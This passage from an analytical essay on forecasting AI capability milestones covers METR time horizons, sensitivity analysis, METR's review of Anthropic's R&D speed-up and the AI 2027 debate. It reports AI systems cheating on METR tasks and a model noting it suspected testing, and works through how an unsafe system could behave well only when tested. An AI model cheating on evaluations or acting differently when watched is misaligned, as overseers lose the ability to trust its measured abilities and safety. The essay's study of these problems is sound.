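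A fairer way to test a suspected change is to see which trend best predicts new data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The time-horizon series also gives a reason to wait for more data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be more like three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster pace then, but a larger set of tasks and AI systems later confirmed it.

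### Tests that stop measuring

The Kalman filter assumes that a test's errors are random, of known size and unrelated to the hidden level. All three assumptions can fail for the most capable AI systems.

METR calculates an AI system's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR can locate that point only if the system fails enough of the tasks. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the interval spans nearly eleven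 months of progress.

A lower bound such as "at least 16 hours" is still informative, but a forecaster shouldn't record it as a measurement of 16 hours. Suppose the forecaster thinks a system's true time horizon is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 80 hours, and that METR would report "at least 16 hours" 20% of the time if it were 10, 70% of the time if it were 20, and always if it were 80. After that report, the probabilities become 11%, 37% and 53%. Treating 16 hours as an ordinary measurement would instead have favoured 20 hours and nearly ruled out 80. It could also make progress appear to slow when it hadn't, since every better system released later would get the same score.

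METR's page also has gaps. When METR added Mythos Preview, it listed Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the systems it had not measured, and it warns readers not to treat its series as a complete record. A missing reading is easy to handle in a filter, which lets the uncertainty grow until the next one.

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else about a test. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the system had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. More runs would not narrow this range, because it comes from the choice of how to count cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating, and the reviewers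 then decide whether to rescore a run. Evaluators can also be too strict. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes cases, documented by researchers in January 2026, in which AI systems followed their instructions correctly but lost credit for aiming at a score threshold.

When an AI system cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may understate the system's underlying ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. A forecaster who wants to know what work the system can be trusted with should use a figure near the low end of the range between these two estimates. For milestones about dangerous capabilities, the low figure is less reassuring, because skilful cheating may itself make a system dangerous.

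AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote, unprompted, that it suspected it was being tested. The problem is worst for safeguards. Suppose an unsafe system misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, a safe one never does, and testers see no misbehaviour in 500 conversations. If the unsafe system would behave the same way in tests, it had only a 0.7% chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is about 150. If there is instead an even chance that the unsafe system would recognise every test conversation and behave well throughout, it had about a 50% chance of passing, and the ratio drops to about 2. Even a million more conversations would not raise the ratio above 2, so testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise to learn more.

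### What METR found inside Anthropic

Time horizons have become hard to interpret just as more forecasters want to know whether AI is speeding up its own development. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. For eleven weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and its records of computing power, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen key employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR staff worked from these records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

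METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

Much of the value of this estimate comes from AI systems the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the growth rate had not otherwise changed.

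The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate was only 1.4 when METR included AI systems from all developers. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

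METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR reasonably gave these polls little weight, since someone who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same training run.

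Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would risk giving other companies a roadmap for going faster.

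Because METR could publish its main conclusions freely, the redactions probably did not push the headline figure up or down. But readers cannot fully check the figure, so they have to decide how far to trust METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic but depends on the company for access. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. In METR's favour, its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely before they saw the evidence, so they were not confirming what they already believed.

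Suppose a forecaster initially estimated the speed-up at 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and treats METR's judgement as a measurement of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Kalman filter raises the estimate to 1.4, still well below METR's 2. A forecaster with a less certain initial estimate should move further.

The investigation also shows how much outsiders can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, using numbers in that private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of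 mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When the undisclosed level is this close to a threshold and the measurements are this rough, the evidence supports roughly even odds that the threshold has been crossed, and saying "not yet" hides that uncertainty.

### What happens in real work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026 shortly after METR's report, that forecasters should pay less attention to benchmarks now that companies have begun to publish how AI performs on their own internal work. OpenAI had released monthly success rates for its AI systems on internal tasks of different lengths, and Google had released a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates from these data an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure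 includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

For comparison, he converts scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling at 80% success. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap was expected, because METR times its tasks with skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. This leaves a factor of three or four to explain. METR also uses tasks that are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that AI systems do worse on messy ones.

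The 33-fold gap in levels matters less than it seems to, because it is only about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling every four months. Naam also observes that exponential growth soon closes such gaps. His claim about growth is more important. He says that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's series predict. If that continued, milestones defined by real work would arrive much later than benchmark trends suggest.

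### Why the two readings differ

METR measured the growth of benchmark scores at Anthropic, and Naam measured success at tasks that employees of OpenAI and Google chose to give to AI. Both could be right about what they measured, but forecasters need a third quantity, because most hazard milestones depend on what AI systems can do when someone uses them seriously on difficult, open-ended work.

METR's approach could overstate growth in that quantity because its index favours tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. Naam thinks much of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's figures fit that view. Mother Jones reports that a measure in OpenAI's November release, similar to METR's main one, showed only a small increase in the rate of progress. Comparing the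 two companies seems more informative than comparing benchmarks with office work, because the type of measurement stays roughly the same.

Naam's data could understate growth because people change what they ask of AI as it improves. Suppose an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 60% to 80% when the task is clear, and from 20% to 40% when it is messy. Employees notice, and the messy share of what they delegate rises from a quarter to three quarters. The overall success rate stays at 50%, even though the AI has become much better at both kinds of task. Four months is also a short time over which to judge a trend, and OpenAI changed its method between its two releases.

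Selection may have biased METR's follow-up to its study of open-source developers. The first study found that AI made tasks take 19% longer in early 2025. In the later data, which METR (2026) reported in February, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI may have been missing from the experiment, so METR concluded that the true speed-up could be much higher.

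Other indirect measurements depend just as heavily on their assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He argued that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is an obvious weak point, since AI systems can easily write more lines than a task needs.

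Even a real acceleration could have a cause other than AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only the growth of training compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can't keep increasing its spending at the same rate forever, whereas a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups.

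### Data that would separate them

A company could help most by keeping a fixed sample of real tasks, including messy ones, and running every new AI system on it. Employees' changing habits could then no longer hide an improvement. If success on the fixed sample rose as fast as expected from benchmarks while success in daily use stayed flat, the slow growth Naam found would come from harder requests. If both stayed flat, he would be right that benchmark progress isn't reaching real work.

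If one company published both kinds of measurement for the same months, readers could see how much of the disagreement comes from differences between Anthropic and OpenAI. To find out how much of the speed-up AI causes, a company could randomly assign some research teams to use an older AI system for a few weeks. That would be expensive, and teams that share code and ideas would blur the comparison, but the result would depend much less on employees' beliefs about their own productivity.

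McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own speed of progress within weeks. Monthly success rates on internal tasks, in the form OpenAI has used, would help outside forecasters more than another estimate based on benchmarks. Until someone releases such data, a forecaster can keep using both growth rates and assign a probability to each, as in the calculation for April 2024. The forecaster should then give METR's rate more weight for milestones defined by test scores and Naam's more weight for those defined by real work.

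## Which assumptions move the forecast

Forecasters disagree about several inputs to a capability forecast, including the growth rate, how capable today's AI systems are, and how capable a system must be to reach a given milestone. Before arguing about an input, it helps to know the forecast's sensitivity to it, which is how much the forecast changes when only that input changes within its plausible range.

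### The extrapolation formula

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the wait for a milestone is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. This is a convenient starting point because better systems have since reached the limits of METR's tasks. If a milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon must grow 167-fold, which takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. That would take about 30 months at four months per doubling, or about 52 months at seven.

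The other inputs affect the date less than the growth rate does. At the faster rate, tripling the required horizon to 6,000 hours makes the date about 6 months later, and assuming that METR's reading is 20% too high makes it about 1.3 months later. A difference between 10 and 12 hours in the best AI system's horizon therefore barely changes the date, while a difference between doubling every four months and every seven changes it by nearly two years. Disagreements about the required horizon matter when they are large, since each factor of ten changes the date by 13 months at the faster rate.

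METR made a similar calculation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. To test the estimate's sensitivity, METR randomly altered the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, such as the limited number of tasks and the noise in human completion times, and calculated a new date each time. Its central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. When METR used only the trend since 2024, much of the probability moved to 2027 or even late 2026. Changing the trend therefore moved the date by about the width of the interval. METR also warned that most of its uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between its tasks and real work, which the calculation left out.

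Safeguard milestones have no long public series to extrapolate, so a forecaster has to test how much the result depends on their judgements instead. In the auditing example, a starting probability of 30% and a likelihood ratio of 3 gave 56%. Starting at 20% would give 43%. With the starting probability kept at 30%, raising the trial's chance of success if the milestone were not on its way from 20% to 30% would cut the ratio to 2 and give 46%. The two changes lower the forecast by similar amounts, so both judgements deserve about equal scrutiny.

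### Varying all the inputs together

The figures so far come from changing one input while holding the others fixed. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that this method leaves most combinations of inputs untested. They calculate that with ten inputs it misses more than 99.75% of the space of possible inputs. The method works well only if the inputs' effects add up, and often they don't, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another (an interaction).

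The alternative is to draw all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, calculate the forecast thousands of times and see how widely the results spread. Saltelli and colleagues call this uncertainty analysis. Sensitivity analysis then divides the spread among the inputs. The usual tools are the indices devised by the mathematician Ilya Sobol', which *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes as the recommended practice. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value:

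S = Var(E[W | X]) / Var(W)

Here W is the waiting time and X is the input. The total index also includes X's interactions with other inputs. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) points out that if the first-order and total indices are nearly equal, the first-order indices can be read almost directly as each input's contribution.

Suppose a forecaster treats three inputs as independent and gives each two equally likely values: a doubling time of four or seven months, a required horizon of 667 or 6,000 hours, and a present horizon of 9.6 or 12 hours. The waiting time then averages 41 months, with a standard deviation of 14.5. The doubling time accounts for 61% of the variance, the required horizon for 36% and the present horizon for 0.4%. Interactions account for the remaining 3%, so changing one input at a time was a reasonable approximation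 in this case.

But these shares depend on the ranges. If the required horizon is equally likely to be 200 or 20,000 hours, its share rises to 68%, and the share of the doubling time falls to 26%. A forecaster can therefore make an assumption look harmless by giving it too narrow a range. Saltelli and colleagues mention that someone might do this deliberately, because an honest analysis may produce a wider range of results than the client wants.

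### When growth is faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, and each later one takes a fixed fraction d of the time of its predecessor, then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The waits below, in months, assume a present horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
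|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| 20,000 hours | 43 | 34 | 27 |
| 2 million hours | 69 | 47 | 34 |
| Infinite | never | 80 | 40 |

In the last column, the required horizon matters much less. Raising it from one year of work to a thousand adds only a year to the wait. The wait also never exceeds T / (1 − d), or 40 months, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time.

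Whether growth accelerates matters more, especially for the hardest milestones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the forecast reaches 2,000 hours 8 months sooner than it would with steady doubling, and 2 million hours 36 months sooner. Testing this assumption only at 2,000 hours would therefore make it look minor. The length of the first doubling also matters a lot, because the total wait is proportional to it. If the first doubling took seven months instead of four, the 22-month wait for 2,000 hours under accelerating growth would become 38 months.

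### How METR's analysis affects its readings

Small errors in the current time horizon change the forecast date very little, but METR's estimates of the horizon now depend on choices that could change them by much more than 20%. A METR note published on 20 March 2026 examined these choices, mostly using Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% time horizon at the time.

METR has about 230 tasks, and each AI system usually attempts each of them eight times. The curve that METR fits to the results is logistic, so the probability of success on a task of t hours is

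p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour and 10 minutes when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1. An error in β therefore changes the 80% horizon even when the 50% horizon is right.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake of this kind. It used regularization, a standard technique that in this case penalized steep slopes. METR had not meant the penalty to have any real effect, but it made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are far shorter than the horizon of a strong AI system, and none is longer than 30 hours, so METR has little data on where the curve should lie for long tasks. A flatter curve through the results on short tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons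 of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts that a strong AI system will almost never fail a very short task, but real systems occasionally do, and fitting the curve to those failures flattens all of it. METR's analyst replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Better results should not shorten a time horizon, so the drop is good evidence that the curve fits badly. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When the analyst tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system did best.

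The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so AI systems might have seen them in training. Removing these tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0 to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the analyst suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

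Task lengths are also uncertain. METR times people doing the tasks where it can and otherwise has a researcher estimate the length. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To gauge the effect, the analyst added noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though the analyst could not rule out corrections from zero to 60%.

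These corrections translate into waiting time through the extrapolation formula:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Added wait at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 1.7 months |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

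The analyst believes the biggest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of statistical method, is which tasks METR happened to include. METR's published intervals already include this uncertainty and often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is equivalent to four months either way.

The table understates the effect because it holds the doubling time at four months. A correction that lowers recent readings more than older ones also slows the measured growth. Suppose the horizon appeared to rise from 45 minutes to 12 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings. If the last reading should have been 9.6 hours, there were only 3.7 doublings, and each took 4.35 months. The wait for 2,000 hours then lengthens by four months instead of 1.3. The size of the change therefore depends on whether a correction applies equally to old and new systems. METR had the same problem in 2025, when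 it calculated a doubling time of about 70 days from another set of software tasks, half the 143 days it got from its own tasks for 2024. It attributed the difference to time estimates that were too short for the easiest tasks, which made weak systems look weaker and growth look faster.

### The argument over AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a model forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizons. In June, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the calculation and its code. The forecasters replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

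Titotal mainly criticized the assumption of accelerating growth. The forecasters had given it a weight of about 45% and assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, with no uncertainty about the 10%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Titotal pointed out that this date does not depend on the present horizon, so an AI system with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach that point at the same time as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

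The forecasters answered that anyone who changes the present horizon should also change the doubling time. In their view, doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, so a system with a much shorter horizon would also have a much longer doubling time. Lowering the starting point should therefore shift the whole curve later. That seems right if one accepts their theory, but it doesn't show that growth accelerates. It also illustrates a general weakness of changing one input at a time, since some combinations of inputs make no sense.

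The forecasters rely mainly on two arguments that time horizons will grow faster than steady doubling. First, an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. Second, long projects depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Improving at these skills should help an AI system with many long tasks at once, so doubling its time horizon from one year to two should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

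The argument from infinite horizons implies that the curve must eventually bend upward, but growth could stay close to exponential until long after the milestone. The argument also depends on measuring tasks by how long they take people. If one measured them by steps instead, some might always be too hard. The argument from general skills bears more directly on the timing, but it rests on intuition. Eli Lifland wrote down how much easier he expected successive doublings to become, without checking what this implied for the curve. His estimates led him to conclude that the project's curve accelerated too much at short horizons. He expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons between weeks and months. The forecasters nevertheless concluded that they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%.

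Titotal also showed that the same METR results could support very different forecasts. He fitted the project's type of curve and a different accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters accepted this point but disagreed about how to respond. Titotal preferred METR's simple exponential to a calculation with many more inputs than the eleven data points could support. The forecasters argued that they would have to adjust for the factors it left out anyway, and that including them in the calculation made their guesses visible.

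That defence depends on the code being correct and accurately described. Titotal ran the calculation backwards and found it implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, although the forecasters believed that AI had sped research up slightly. The cause was a bug in how the code calculated speeds between the start and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The forecasters had estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two speeds, 3.06, but the forecasters had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed of 1.87. Correcting this alone made the median date nine months later. Titotal also found that the other method's curve for a research benchmark never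 entered the simulation, which used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. They said that the curve had informed those dates, admitted that they should have made this clearer, and dropped the benchmark from their next version.

After the forecasters addressed all the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few of their own, the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters called changes like this normal in a young field and noted that 30% is still a lot.

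Titotal was right that the published calculation looked more solid than it was. Its median moved by 27 months after corrections and improvements, so it should have had a much wider range. His stronger conclusion, that people should not base decisions on such work, does not follow, because a 30% chance would justify many of the same precautions as a 55% chance. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thezvi suggests that much of the disagreement is about how closely a forecasting model has to match past data, and thinks that titotal sometimes demands too much. Publishing the code at least let readers substitute their own views. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, mentions that its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because that kind of growth looked suspicious.

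### Probabilities, ranges and decisions

When a forecast's inputs are very uncertain, a single probability may give a false impression of knowledge. Lohn (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He gives the example of a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so he puts the "Belief" in rolling a star at 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Judging by the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3, but that single figure hides how much is unknown, which the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows.

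Lohn proposes that experts split their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. An expert who claims to know everything relevant could reach 25% with a split of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, while one who claims to know almost nothing could reach it with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

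The added questions seem useful and take little effort to ask. The arithmetic for combining the answers is less convincing. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they regard everything else as unknown, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both figures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that asking experts for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

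The main objection is that people have to act. In the reply to titotal, Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which has high upfront costs and pays off over a whole career. A student who ignores AGI because it is speculative is acting as if it were far away, while one who avoids all long commitments is acting as if it might be close. Both rely on an implicit probability estimate, which is harder to examine than a stated one.

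Suppose a security programme costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million if a hazard milestone arrives within three years. It is worth buying, on average, if the probability is above 10%. A range of 30 to 60% is therefore enough to make the decision, but a range of 2 to 60% is not. One commenter on the forecasters' reply suggests choosing the option whose worst case over the range is least bad. That favours buying the programme, since the worst expected loss without it is $6 million. But the same rule would also approve a programme that cost $5.9 million, so it amounts to putting all the weight on 60%, which may be sensibly cautious but is still a choice about how to weight the range.

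A forecaster can instead give a probability together with the assumption that moves it most. In the earlier example with three uncertain inputs, the milestone has about a 38% chance of arriving within three years. That chance is 75% if horizons double every four months and zero if they double every seven, and the forecaster treats the two rates as equally likely. A buyer who distrusts those even odds can substitute others. The $1 million programme is worth its price as long as the faster rate has more than about a 13% chance.

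## When the forecasting model or the question changes

The sensitivity tests above mostly changed the numbers in a formula. Forecasters also replace the formula itself, and sometimes they start forecasting a different event under a similar name. Either change can move a published date by years without any news about AI, so readers have to separate its effect from that of new data.

### Updating a forecasting model and replacing it

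A forecasting model consists of a structure and some parameters. In the extrapolation formula, the structure is the assumption that time horizons double at a steady rate, and the parameters are the doubling time, the present horizon and the required horizon. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to doubling times of four and seven months, then sees two unusually good AI systems released and comes to favour four months. This is an update within the forecasting model, and Bayes' rule gives its size. If the forecaster instead decides that each doubling will take less time than the last, they have replaced the model. Bayes' rule can't give the size of this change, because the old calculation assigned the new structure no probability.

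A forecaster who has thought of both structures beforehand can avoid the problem with Bayesian model averaging, which treats the choice of forecasting model as one more uncertain quantity:

P(event) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

Here P₁ is the probability of the event according to the first forecasting model, and the weight w₁ is the probability that this model is the right one. When new data arrive, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that its model had assigned to those data, then renormalises the weights by dividing them all by their total so that they add up to one again.

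Suppose a hazard milestone has a 20% chance of occurring by the end of 2028 if growth is steady and a 60% chance if growth accelerates. A forecaster who gives the two growth models equal weight arrives at a combined forecast of 40%. The next test result then falls in a range that was twice as probable under accelerating growth as under steady growth. The weights become one third for steady growth and two thirds for accelerating growth, which raises the forecast to about 47%. This calculation doesn't include any change the result makes to the 20% and 60% estimates.

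The method's weakness is that it uses only the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasting models gave the result. The forecast would be 47% whether those probabilities were 20% and 40% or 0.2% and 0.4%. In the second case both models predicted the result very badly, and the sensible conclusion is that both are flawed. Renormalising hides this because it divides all the probability among the models on the list. More data can make this worse. If the accelerating-growth model gives each of ten independent results twice the probability that the other model does, its weight will reach 99.9%, even if both models are bad.

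One remedy is to reserve some weight for the possibility that every forecasting model is wrong. Suppose the forecaster reserves 10%, splits the rest equally between the two models, and guesses that a result like this would have had a 5% probability if both were wrong. The result had a probability of 0.2% under one model and 0.4% under the other, so the unknown alternative now has a weight of 65%. If the forecaster also guesses that this alternative implies a 30% chance of the milestone, the combined forecast is 36%. Most of that figure rests on guesses. The calculation is mainly useful as a sign that the forecaster should look for a better theory.

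The forecaster then has to test the new theory on results other than those that prompted it, as they would test a suspected change in the growth rate.

### Separating new data from a new calculation

When a forecaster changes the data and the forecasting model at the same time, the published dates alone don't show what each change did. Four runs of the calculation do. The forecaster runs the old forecasting model on the old data and on the new data, then does the same with the new forecasting model. Here are some invented median dates, in decimal years:

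| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old forecasting model | 2031.0 | 2029.5 |
| New forecasting model | 2033.0 | 2030.5 |

The headline estimate moved half a year earlier, from 2031.0 to 2030.5, because two much larger changes nearly cancelled out. The new data made the date 1.5 years earlier under the old forecasting model and 2.5 years earlier under the new one, an average of 2 years earlier. The new forecasting model made the date 2 years later on the old data and 1 year later on the new data, an average of 1.5 years later. The two averages add up to the half-year change.

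Averaging over both orders is a convention for dividing the credit fairly. A reader who is convinced that the new forecasting model is better should use that model's row, in which the data moved the date by 2.5 years. A difference between the rows means that the data's effect on the date depends on the model. The method extends to more changes, but each one doubles the number of runs. Three changes, such as new data, a new structure and a new definition, need eight runs, and the forecaster can then average each change's effect over the six possible orders.

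The forecaster can make the comparison only if they have kept the old code and data usable. Repeating it with the probability of reaching the milestone by a fixed date is also useful, because a small change in a flat distribution can move the median by years.

### Changes to the question

Changing the wording of a milestone can shift its probability as much as years of progress. The auditing test discussed earlier requires auditors to find the hidden objective in at least nine of ten test models. If they have an 85% chance of success with each model, independently, they have a 54% chance of passing. Lowering the bar to eight out of ten raises that chance to 82%, although the auditors are no better than before.

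When a question is reworded, the practical solution is to publish two forecasts that day, one for the old question and one for the new. The difference between them measures the effect of the new wording, and readers can use it to join the two series. This would be especially useful for forecasts about the safeguard goals that companies keep revising.

### The AI Futures Project, from 2025 to early 2026

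The AI Futures Project provides the best public record of a forecasting group changing its data, parameters, structure and question. The second column shows that the median dates given by its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and by Eli Lifland are not a single series.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
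| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 described AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was already 2028, and many readers mistook 2027 for the forecasters' central estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the contributors, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The wider team also disagreed considerably, with FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expecting superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

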